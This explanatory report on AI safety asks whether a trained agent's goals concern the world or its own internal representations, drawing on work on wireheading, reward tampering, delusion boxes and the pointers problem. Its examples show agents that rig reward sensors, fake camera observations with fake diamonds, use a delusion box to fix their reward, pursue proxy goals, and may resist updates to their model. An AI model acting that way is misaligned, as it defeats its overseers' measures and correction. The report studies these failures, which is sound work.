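# Whether a trained agent's goals refer to the world or to its own internal representations

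## What the question is and the experiment that raises it

A trained agent is a computer program that has learned from practice to choose actions that bring about some result, such as getting out of a maze or winning a game. It receives only signals from its surroundings, builds an internal picture from them and acts on that picture. Its goal, if it has one, could therefore concern either the surroundings or the picture. Both kinds of goal usually lead to the same behavior, because the easiest way to make an accurate picture show success is to succeed. That makes the difference hard to detect, though researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have reasons to try.

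The question arises in a thought experiment in which a developer trains an agent to fetch a diamond. At the start of each trial, the agent stands in a hallway and watches someone carry the diamond into the left room or the right room. Both doors close. The agent then walks down the hallway, opens one door and earns a point if it comes out with the diamond. After many thousands of trials, it almost always opens the correct door. Nothing in the hallway shows where the diamond went, so the agent must store the location internally. An experimenter studies the numbers inside the agent and finds one pattern when the diamond is on the left and another when it is on the right. On the next trial, the diamond goes into the left room. While the agent is still walking, the experimenter replaces the "left" pattern with the "right" pattern. The agent walks into the right room, where there is no diamond.

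One explanation is that the agent has a world-directed goal, meaning a goal that is met only if something is true outside the agent's own representations. On this account, the agent wants an actual diamond and went to the wrong room because it was mistaken about where the diamond was. The other explanation is that the agent has a representation-directed goal, which is met when the agent's internal state represents something as true, whether or not it is. On this account, the agent was trying to get into the internal state that registers "diamond in hand", and it expected the room it chose to put it in that state. In this report, "the two readings" means these two hypotheses about a given agent.

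Both goals fit the agent's behavior, because either would lead it to open the right-hand door. In both cases, the agent starts from the same edited information and predicts that if it opens that door, it will find the diamond and pick it up. An agent with a world-directed goal rates that future highly because there is a diamond in it, while one with a representation-directed goal does so because the future ends with the right internal state.

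The experiment doesn't support either reading over the other. The experimenter changed only the inside of the agent and the behaviour followed, but any agent that acts on information will act on planted false information, whatever it wants. Nor does the agent's going where it thought the diamond was show that it wanted the diamond. Because of how planning works, the agent would behave the same way under either reading, so a cleverer arrangement of rooms would not show which is right.

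### What is inside the agent

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability, written π(a | s), to each action a in each situation s. In most current agents, a neural network computes the policy. The network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training.

In reinforcement learning, the training environment gives out a number called the reward. A program runs the policy, records the rewards and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives a very simple case. Its agents receive an image of a small maze and move up, down, left or right. Reaching a particular object, such as a red cross, gives a reward of +1 and ends the trial. Each step that doesn't reach the object gives a reward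 of −0.1, so shorter routes lead to a higher total.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between its input and its action, and they change with every input. The experimenter looked at the activations because the weights stay fixed once training stops, so anything the diamond agent has picked up about this particular trial has to be in its activations.

Those activations may contain latent variables and a belief state. A latent variable is a quantity that the agent infers rather than observes directly, such as whether the diamond is in the left room. The pointers problem is the hard question of what in the world, if anything, such a variable corresponds to. A belief state is the internal summary that the agent uses to predict and choose. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the hidden states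 of a process, updated by Bayes' rule as each observation arrives. If the agent starts out considering both rooms equally likely, and its glimpse down the hallway is accurate nine times in ten, then after seeing the diamond go left its belief state is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right.

A world model is the part of the agent that predicts how the world changes, including in response to its own actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines it precisely as an approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability that an action turns one state into another. The belief that the diamond is probably on the left is therefore part of the agent's belief state, while the prediction that opening the door of the room with the diamond leads to holding the diamond is part of its world model. The paper also proves that if an agent can reliably reach goals many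 steps away, its policy determines such a model to within a bounded error, so training may give an agent a world model even if its developer never built one in. This doesn't help to choose between the readings, because an agent needs predictions to plan with either kind of goal.

### Reading a belief and changing it

To read the diamond's location from the agent's activations, the experimenter would use a small classifier called a probe. They would record activations over many trials, label each recording with the room the diamond was actually in, and train the probe to predict that label.

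Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating a grid written out as text. Their better probe identified the contents of a cell about 70% of the time, and it recovered a blurry map on which the goal was usually within a square or two of its true place. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best available on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, more than half would have been correct on the decoded one. As in the two-room result, the agent made mistakes in the world while acting fairly well by its own picture of it, but here nobody had edited anything.

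A probe shows only that information is present. As *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out, whether the network uses the information is a further matter, and testing it takes an intervention that changes the target and leaves the rest alone. Hence the activation edit, in which an experimenter overwrites some activations while the network is running. In *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks that model the board game Othello and variants of it, the researchers added a probe's own weights to the activations to flip a piece from one player to the other, and the network predicted as if the board had changed. An edit of this kind, aimed at what the agent represents as true, is a belief edit. (Further training can serve the same purpose.)

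Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks to predict the behaviour of simple interacting automata, then inserted the belief state that a different history would have produced. In their main experiment, this edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and producing the predictions that the new belief called for, although some of the other processes they tried were hard to steer. Their networks only make predictions and don't fetch anything.

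The nearest real counterpart to the diamond agent is a maze-solver that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent had been trained with reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese. About halfway through the network, they found eleven channels (grids of activations laid out roughly like the maze) that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They could often send the agent to a chosen spot by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large value.

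This result is impressive, but it is messier than the story about the diamond. Some spots were hard to steer to, and physically moving the cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the eleven channels don't capture. It is also unclear what the edit changed. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but one could just as well call them the agent's belief about where the cheese is. In the two-room example, the experimenter changes a belief and leaves the goal alone by stipulation, but with a real network someone would have to show that.

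Language models have been harder to control by editing their activations. Arghal and colleagues found that replacing activations changed their agent's choices only when they did it at every layer at once and at certain positions in the text. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with the same model and split an agent into its belief about the current state, its preferences over outcomes, and a decision mechanism that turns the two into an action. The decision mechanism can fail on its own. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Transplanting a stretch of written reasoning from another decision redirected the model's choice, while the activation edits they tried gave limited control. The experiment therefore depends on the assumption that the agent follows the edit.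 That assumption won't hold everywhere, and where it fails, the result is not evidence for or against either reading.

### The reward is not the goal

Rewarding an agent for getting diamonds doesn't guarantee that diamonds become its goal. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the network's weights, and the trained network need not represent that number or aim at diamonds.

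Brown and Young trained 108 agents, most of them on one object and then on another, and afterwards put each agent in mazes that held two objects. The agents chose consistently enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, for about 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting. After the second stage of training, agents were still drawn to shapes and colours from the first stage, even when the second reward had nothing to do with those features, so they were not simply pursuing whatever had been rewarded most recently.

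Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent performs competently in situations unlike its training but pursues a goal that nobody intended. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces it to a proxy goal, which calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but different behaviour later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard example, a video-game agent that earned reward if and only if it collected a coin. The reward was correct throughout, but during training the coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway.

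The diamond agent's goal is open to the same two readings. Every time it picked up a diamond in training, its internal state also registered "diamond in hand". The reward arrived when both were true, so it could not favour one goal over the other.

### Why it matters which reading is true

Suppose someone offers the diamond agent a headset that will show it a diamond in its hand for the rest of the trial. If its goal is world-directed and it understands what the headset does, it has a reason to refuse, because it can foresee that it would have no diamond but believe it had one. For the same reason, it should want working sensors and honest informants. An agent with a representation-directed goal lacks this reason to refuse and may accept the headset. A capable one may build its own, which would be wireheading (securing a high evaluation by interfering with whatever produces it).

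Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the problem from the designer's side. You want the agent to put an apricot on a plate, so you watch the plate and press a reward button when you see one there. This works as long as the agent can only get you to press the button by putting a real apricot on the plate. It stops working once the agent can easily make a fake that fools you, or can take control of the button. The designer wants an agent that uses any new abilities to produce apricots more effectively. An agent that was pursuing the reward signal all along will use them to get the signal instead, and if training never offered a way to get it without a real apricot, the two agents will have looked the same until then.

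Two other questions are easy to confuse with this one. The first is whether the agent has a goal at all or only learned responses. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a game-playing agent that seemed to run on task-specific reflexes, while Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness has no objective measure. The second is whether the goal is the one the designers intended. The agent in the coin game may well have been aiming at the actual end of the level, in which case its goal would refer to the world even though the designers didn't intend it.

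## Four things a goal can be about: reward, observations, beliefs and the world

There is a quick argument that no agent could aim at the actual end of a level, an actual diamond or anything else outside itself:

1. An agent can choose only on the basis of what it represents.
2. Whatever guides an agent's choices is what its goal is about.
3. So every goal is about representations.

If the argument worked, every agent would have a representation-directed goal and there would be nothing left to find out.

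Step 1 is true. A diamond that doesn't affect an agent's activations can't affect what the agent does. Hibbard (2015) accepts this in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* and applies it to agent design. Ideally, an agent's utility function, the rule that scores outcomes for it, would take the state of the environment as its input, but Hibbard calls that impossible because agents have no direct access to their environments.

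Step 2 confuses what an agent uses to compute its goal with what the goal is about. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives an everyday example. Hibbard can't see his dogs but believes they are in the kitchen, infers from the silence that they are resting, and judges that they are reasonably happy. That judgement relies entirely on a mental model, but Hibbard cares about the dogs themselves. If they had slipped out of the back door an hour ago and got lost, the model would still show contented dogs, but things would have gone badly by Hibbard's own standards.

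Another problem with the argument is that it would also show that every belief is about representations, since people can form beliefs only by means of representations. The belief that the diamond is in the left room would then be about the believer's own mind, and it would stay true even if the room were empty. Nobody should accept that conclusion about beliefs, and the same reasoning gives no better support for the conclusion about goals.

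Applying the word "about" to whatever the agent computes with would change very little. One agent would still refuse the headset that shows it an imaginary diamond and another would still put it on, so we would need other words for that difference.

However, an agent's representations are physical. The diamond agent's activations are electrical states in a computer chip, as much a part of the world as the diamond is. A representation-directed goal is therefore also, in a loose sense, a goal about the world, specifically the part inside the agent that does the representing.

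This can cause trouble even in a formal definition. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers agents whose utility function takes the whole state of the world as input, including the condition of the agent's reward sensor. One such function scores each state by what the sensor reports in it. An agent with this function will rig its sensor, even though its goal is formally a function of the state of the world. The paper's proof that an agent has no motive to rig its sensor assumes that the utility function ignores the sensor's condition. The definition of a world-directed goal therefore has to mention something outside the agent's own representations.

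An agent that plans toward one of its own internal states has to predict how each plan will change its representations, so its world model has to include those representations. A maze-solver that predicts only where it and the cheese will be can't rank plans by what it will believe afterwards. This is evidence against representation-directed goals in very simple planners, but much weaker evidence against them in a large network, which may have learned to predict its own representations.

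### Four objectives

Suppose an agent is choosing between plans. Write E[x | a] for the average value of x that the agent predicts if it follows plan a, with each outcome weighted by the probability the agent gives it. The agent could be trying to maximise any of these:

- Reward: E[r | a], where r is the number that the agent receives as its reward.
- Observation: E[g(o) | a], where o is what the agent's sensors deliver and g is a rule that scores it.
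- Belief: E[f(b) | a], where b is the belief state that the agent will be in and f is a rule that scores belief states.
- World: E[u(s) | a], where s is the state of the agent's surroundings and u is a rule that scores such states.

On a longer task the agent adds up the scores over all the time steps.

Everitt and Hutter write out the reward and world objectives for a single choice. Their reward-seeking agent picks the action that maximizes Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r, and their "utility agent" picks the action that maximizes Σ B(s | a) u(s). Here B(s | a) is the probability the agent assigns to reaching state s if it takes action a, and B(r | s) is the probability it assigns to receiving reward r in that state.

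Their running example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose it expects to win 60% of its games if it plays honestly and to lose the rest. Honest play is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under either formula. Now suppose it could instead spend the game rewiring its reward sensor to report 1, and lose on the board. Rewiring is worth 1 under the reward formula and −1 under the world formula. Agents using the two formulas make the same predictions, because both formulas use the same B. They use the same internal picture but want different things, which step 2 of the argument rules out.

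Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five ordinary situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor. The reward-seeking agent always chose a state in which the sensor read 3, the highest possible reward, whatever the situation was really worth.

Belief objectives may look like a philosopher's invention, but engineers use them. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) gives the example of active localization, in which a robot tries to become less uncertain about where it is and has no particular place to get to. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the full state, and the ρ marks a version in which the reward depends on the agent's belief.)

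*POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) describes one way to write such a reward. The reward is the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's belief state and a belief that treats every possibility as equally likely. In the two-room experiment, a belief of 0.5 for each room scores 0, a belief of 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and certainty about either room scores 1. An agent with this objective would find out where the diamond was and then have no reason to do anything more with it. With a minus sign in front, the same formula rewards uncertainty, which is useful in privacy-preserving control.

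### Fake diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the objectives lead to different behavior. An agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area. The agent's camera shows only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and a program gives reward according to the number of diamonds in the latest image of the goal area.

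One tile on the grid dispenses fake diamonds. Each time the agent visits it, a diamond appears in one part of the agent's camera image and stays there wherever the agent goes. Another tile does the same with fake rocks. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear.

The agent can easily deliver the one real diamond by moving up one step, moving right one step, and stopping. But it gets the most reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

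| Objective | What it scores in the grid | Recommended plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The number that the reward program pays out | Tape up four fakes, then visit the goal area |
| Observation | Diamonds in the latest image of the goal area | Tape up four fakes, then visit the goal area |
| Belief | How many diamonds the agent expects are really in the goal area | Push the real diamond in |
| World | How many diamonds are really in the goal area | Push the real diamond in |

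The reward and observation objectives lead to the same behavior here because the program computes the reward from the image. This would change if the agent could also rewrite the program to output a higher reward, since an agent that cared only about the image would gain nothing from doing so.

The belief objective favors honest work because the agent knows what it did to its camera. It remembers visiting the dispenser, so when four diamonds appear in the image, it doesn't conclude that there are four diamonds in the goal area. Everitt and Hutter give a similar example in a footnote, in which you look into the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. If you know you are holding the picture, you learn nothing about whether the fridge contains milk.

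A tampering option is, roughly, an available action that changes an agent's later observations, beliefs or rewards without the matching change in the world. Everitt and colleagues define tampering a little differently, since an agent also changes its camera image when it turns its head, which isn't cheating. They count an action as tampering if it changes the relationship between the image and the things that matter for the task more than the designers intended. By this definition, you can't identify tampering from the physics alone, because a camera with a picture taped over its lens still shows what is in front of it.

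The agent and the reward program share a camera, which affects how far the result generalises. Every fake diamond also hides part of the grid from the agent, so even a reward-seeking agent has some reason to keep its view clear. If the program had its own camera, the agent could cover it without blocking its own view.

The observation objective also scores only the latest image. A score that depended on the agent's whole history of actions and observations could penalise a visit to the dispenser. Everitt and colleagues point out that some score of this kind will get the task done whenever a fixed policy can do it reliably. In the grid, the score could reward the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. This has little practical use, because a designer who knows the right moves can simply program them in, but it shows that a goal computed from observations need not reward faking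 them.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already studied the general version of the problem. They imagined a delusion box that sits between an agent and its environment and can change what the agent observes. The agent programs the box by choosing a function d at each step, along with an ordinary action. The environment then produces an observation, and the agent receives d applied to it. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged. The agents are idealised learners with unlimited computing power, and they differ in what they try to maximise and how they weigh the future.

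The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which is part of its observation and can be at most 1. It uses the box to set the reward to 1 permanently. Ring and Orseau work out roughly when it will do this. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to there being a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use one. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent gets full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

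The goal-seeking agent also uses the box. It gets a score of 1 when it reaches its goal, and the score halves with every step it takes. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal without the box but could use the box to fake the right observations in three, then by Ring and Orseau's formula it will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it has the box produce observations that are easy to predict.

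The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. It starts with a large set of environments it might be in and tries to rule out as many as possible. It can't learn anything about the environment behind the box from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it will not keep using the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version that already knows how the environment will respond to its actions, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

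Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three agents have no inherent interest in the environment and care only about "some inner value". That is fair for the agents they defined, but "goal-seeking" is a misleading name for one of them, because its goal is defined as a function of its observations. Their argument doesn't apply to an agent whose goal is about the world, like an explorer who wants to reach the South Pole rather than to have a sequence of polar experiences.

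The knowledge-seeking agent's score measures how far it has narrowed down its own set of possibilities, so its objective is about beliefs, much like that of the robot trying to work out where it is. It keeps looking at the world because that is the only way it can narrow the set down. So the one agent of the four that stays out of the delusion box arguably has a goal directed at its own representations. This makes an agent's refusal to fake its observations weaker evidence for a world-directed goal than it first appears.

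Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the delusion box with the experiment that gave wireheading its name, in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their own brains. The parallel is exact for an agent that receives a reward signal. For other agents, the box extends the idea of wireheading in a way that Hibbard considers natural.

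### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard thought that Ring and Orseau's agents went wrong because their utility functions took observations as input. The proposed repair has two steps. First, the agent uses its history of actions and observations to infer a model of its environment. Second, it computes utility from the variables in that model. The agent is usually unsure what values those variables have, so it takes an average:

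u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history, q is the model that best explains that history, and z is one way the model's hidden variables might have developed. The agent scores each z and weights the score by z's probability.

To show that this works, Hibbard built a tiny environment with three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite value. The agent has two sensors, which show two of the variables. It also has a delusion box, a switch that lets it replace both readings with whatever values it chooses. It scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third variable, which it never sees.

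The agent first has to discover that there is a third variable. While the box is off, the agent's two sensors usually run through a cycle of seven readings. Two on-off variables have only four combinations, so they can't produce a cycle that long on their own. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the readings usually resume where the cycle would have been by then, so the cycle must have continued behind the sensors while the agent was seeing its own fake readings. The shortest model that explains all this has three hidden variables, and the agent attaches its goal to the one its sensors don't show.

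After that, the agent has no reason to use the box. Hibbard later calculated that the agent expects to identify the third variable correctly 99% of the time with the box off and 50% of the time with it on. In another example, where the agent has to predict a variable it can observe, the figures are 87.5% with the box off and 50% with it on.

Hibbard says that this doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, because their results concern utility functions defined from observations alone. His general explanation is that an agent with a model-based utility function needs accurate estimates of the world to score well, so it has to keep observing it.

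That explanation covers only one of two reasons to leave the box alone. The other, from the grid, is that an agent doesn't raise its estimate of anything because of an observation it knows is fake. In a deterministic world, as Hibbard concedes, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it loses nothing by switching the box on. The second reason still applies, because the agent gains nothing by doing so.

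The proposal has other limits. Hibbard shows that it works in two examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The designer also has to specify the goal, such as "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned its model, and hope that something in the model fits. If nothing does, the agent fails or keeps searching. The model can also be wrong. In Hibbard's example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair.

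### Reading the belief correctly

Everitt and colleagues treat Hibbard's proposal as a belief-based reward, in which the designer uses the agent's belief state as the input to the reward function. Observations matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate. This makes the evaluator, the part of the agent that scores outcomes, hard to design, because it has to interpret the belief state correctly.

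They illustrate this with two predictive models that encode the same belief differently. Both assign 90% probability to state 1 and 10% to state 2, but one represents this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose that state 1 is "the diamond is in the goal area" and that the evaluator gives the first number as the reward. When the agent is 90% confident that the diamond is in the goal area, it gets 0.9 with the first model but only 0.1 with the second. With the second model, it can get 0.9 by becoming 90% confident that the diamond is not there, so it has a reason to keep the diamond out, even though the grid is the same in both cases.

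This can happen without tampering, because further training can change how a model encodes its beliefs. An agent that foresees the change may try to prevent updates to its model.

Everitt and colleagues therefore say that belief-based rewards remove the motive to fake observations only if the evaluator can accurately tell from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise the agent may look for belief states that the evaluator misreads. This condition is hard to meet with a neural network, because its designers may not know how to read its internal state.

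The belief state also has to contain the relevant information. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the real diamond only if the diamond might affect a later observation. In the grid it might, because the agent can clear its lens by trying to add a fifth fake. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole image, the model could predict every future image without representing the diamond, and the belief state would have no information about it for the evaluator to use.

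### Is a belief-based objective about beliefs?

Molloy notes that when a belief reward is just an average of rewards for states, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each state is, the problem is an ordinary one with rewards for states. This applies to the simplest belief objective for the diamond agent, which is to maximise the probability that its belief state gives to "I have the diamond", even though that sounds like a representation-directed goal.

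The two-room experiment shows why. The agent is 90% sure that the diamond is on the left, and it is considering opening the left-hand door. It expects that doing so will make it certain whether it has the diamond, with a 90% chance that its confidence goes to 1 and a 10% chance that it goes to 0. Its expected future confidence is therefore 0.9, which is also its probability of getting the diamond. The two numbers are equal for every plan, as long as the agent expects to update its beliefs correctly.

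This holds in Molloy's mathematics because the belief always changes by Bayes' rule, so an action can affect it only by changing the state or producing evidence. Real agents may also be able to change their beliefs directly. Suppose the diamond agent finds a button that would overwrite its beliefs, making it certain that it has the diamond, but leave it without the diamond. If it ranks plans by how confident it will be afterwards, the button scores 1 and the door scores 0.9, so it presses the button. If it uses its present beliefs to predict whether it will have the diamond, the button scores 0 and it opens the door. Either agent could be described as maximising the probability of "I have the diamond" according to its beliefs.

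A reward for certainty, by contrast, can't be replaced by any scoring of rooms and diamonds. A robot gets as much reward for being sure of the wrong location as for being sure of the right one. Its designers presumably wanted it to know where it was, which requires a true belief, but a reward computed from the belief alone doesn't depend on whether the belief is true.

The literature describes the goal in Hibbard's proposal both as about the agent's model and as about the world. Hibbard says explicitly that the variable in the utility function belongs to the agent's model, not to the actual environment. Everitt and Hutter say that agents of this kind optimise the state of the environment rather than the evidence they receive, but also that the utility function takes internal representations as its input. These descriptions are compatible because what an agent computes with can differ from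 what it is trying to achieve. The formula specifies only what the agent computes with. Whether the goal is about the world depends on how the agent uses the formula to rank its plans, and on what, if anything, connects the variable in its model to an actual diamond.

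## What an agent's internal variables refer to

Suppose the diamond agent's world model contains a latent variable D, for whether the agent is holding the diamond, and the agent prefers plans that it expects to make D true. D is only a number inside a network, so if the agent's goal concerns an actual diamond, something must connect the number to the diamond, and it is hard to say what. Wentworth (2020) describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* for an idealised agent that stands in for a human. Wentworth wanted to know how an AI system could help such an agent, but the argument applies to anything that plans with a world model.

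The agent's model represents causes and effects among a great many variables. A few are observations, such as the light reaching the agent's eyes. The rest, such as trees, cars and other people, are latent. The observations don't determine the values of the latent variables. For example, even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

Nearly everything the agent cares about is latent, so its utility function u takes latent variables as its input. People, for example, care about their families and not about how many photons hit their eyes. The agent cares about the variables' true values rather than its own estimates, just as Hibbard cares about the dogs rather than a mental picture of them. It may never learn those values. In a later review of the post, Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch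 it out of the solar system. If they leave your name off, you haven't got what you paid for, though you will never know.

An agent that is uncertain about its latent variables X can only pick the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | a]. That average is an estimate of u(X), so u(X) should have a true value. But X belongs to the agent's model, which may be wrong about what exists. Wentworth imagines someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. Since there are no ghosts, their happiness has no true value to estimate.

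The pointers problem is to say which things in the environment, if any, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks some variables clearly correspond to something. For example, trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world model could still discover that it can learn about other trees by examining one.

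The ghost example also shows that a goal can fail to refer to anything without being about the agent's own representations. Someone who cares about ghosts would refuse a pill that made them falsely believe in happy ghosts. Their goal is about the world, even though nothing in the world could satisfy it.

None of this shows up in what the agent does at the moment of choice because, as Wentworth notes, behaviour depends only on the agent's estimates. Someone who lights incense for ghosts will do so whether or not ghosts exist, as long as they have seen the same evidence. Behaviour also can't reveal how much an agent values things that its choices never affect, such as the happiness of a stranger it will never meet.

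Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, explains how a variable with no clear counterpart in the world gets into a model. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another rather than a single hidden condition. A model that represents it with one hidden variable may still fit the data as well, and be simpler and faster to use. So the fact that a latent variable helps a model predict well with little computation doesn't prove that it corresponds to any single thing, and the same applies to variables that a network learns in training.

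Demski then imagines an AI system that understands all the linked problems in detail but has no variable for depression. The system should not settle for convincing people that depression is cured. Demski proposes that its estimates should track the truth as understood by the people it helps, so that they have good reason to think its estimate of depression rises and falls with depression itself. If the system only had to match their estimates, it could succeed by fooling them.

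### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of mind have argued about the same problem for decades, mostly using the example of a frog catching flies. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, sets out the standard case. When a small dark thing moves across a frog's field of view, an internal state makes the frog shoot out its tongue. The thing is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet from a BB gun. The problem is to explain whether the state represents a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing, and why it doesn't represent the pattern on the frog's retina, which is present every time.

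Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* separates two questions about a frog's internal state. The first, the distality problem, is why the state is about anything outside the frog at all, when the retina is a nearer cause. The second is whether the state represents the thing in front of the frog as a fly or as a moving speck. People who agree that the state is about that thing can still disagree about the second question.

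For the diamond agent, the choice between fly and speck is a choice between a diamond and anything that glitters like one. Both goals are about the world, although a glass replica would satisfy the second. The distality problem bears more directly on whether the agent's goal refers to the world or to its own representations. Light from the diamond produces a camera image, and the image produces activations. If D were about the image, the agent would have a goal about its observations. If D were about the activations, the goal would be about the agent's own representations.

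**Causal theories** hold that a state is about whatever causes it. The crudest version makes mistakes impossible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her thought is about whatever causes it, it means "a cat or a small fox", so she was right.

Jerry Fodor tried to repair this with a theory of asymmetric dependency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. Foxes trigger Joan's cat thoughts only because cats do. If cats stopped triggering them, foxes would stop too, but cats would still trigger them if foxes stopped, so the thoughts are about cats. The test works less well on the diamond agent. If a glass replica looks identical to a diamond through the agent's camera, any change that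 stopped one from triggering D would also stop the other, so the dependence is symmetric. Diamonds also trigger D only through camera images. If the images stopped triggering D, diamonds would stop too, which makes the images look like the better candidate for what D refers to.

**Teleological theories** explain what a state represents by its function, which depends on its history. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts for doing so, and a damaged heart still has that function. Likewise, a state in a frog can have the function of occurring when there is a fly, and it misrepresents when it occurs without one. Several of these theories allow learning to establish functions too, so they can be applied to a trained network with little modification.

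Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he saw a problem for this view in some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them steer them toward magnetic north, which takes them down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. You could equally say that their magnets misrepresented where the sediment was or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured indicating both, because the magnets indicate the sediment only by indicating the field.

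Dretske's solution requires an animal that can learn new signs of the same thing. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can learn to detect them by smell. No fixed list of sights, sounds and smells captures what its snake state is for, because the list can grow, and the snake is what the signs have in common. Garson prefers this to Peter Schulte's solution, which relies on the way perception keeps an object's apparent size or brightness steady while the retinal image changes. Schulte has to add a rule against contents that are long lists of alternatives, which Garson finds ad hoc.

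The objection to Dretske's solution is that perception that is inborn rather than learned would have no determinate content. The solution also has an awkward consequence for the diamond agent, which has one camera and weights that stay fixed after training. If the agent can't learn a new sign of the diamond, such as the rattle of its box, then by Dretske's standard nothing makes D about the diamond rather than about a long list of images.

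Ruth Millikan looks instead at the part of the animal that uses the state, which in the frog is the mechanism that fires the tongue. Firing the tongue helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it caught food. The pattern on the retina did not nourish them. On her account, the state therefore represents food, which avoids the distality problem.

Karen Neander objected that success has too many conditions. A male hoverfly that chases a female succeeds, in evolutionary terms, only if she is fertile and isn't about to be eaten by a bat. It seems wrong to say the male has made an error whenever she is infertile. Millikan replied that a state can't represent such details unless the animal's senses pick up information about them.

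On this theory, D represents the diamond, since the agent's door-opening succeeded only when the diamond was really in the room. But the reward adjusted the agent's weights, so "something that the reward program will reward" was as much a condition of success as "a diamond" was. Millikan's reply doesn't exclude this second reading, because the two always occurred together in training, and any signal of one was therefore a signal of the other.

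Neander thinks a frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should, not making an error, and that its state represents a small, dark, moving thing. To avoid concluding that the state represents the pattern on the retina, Neander notes that this pattern carries information about the object but not the other way round, and takes the more distant of the two as the content. Schulte replied with an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. If toads evolved to catch the red ones because toads need potassium, Neander's rule makes the toad's state about potassium, a hidden property of the kind Neander wanted to exclude. For the diamond agent, Neander's view suggests that D means a glittering object of a certain shape, so the agent would get what it wanted if it picked up a piece of glass.

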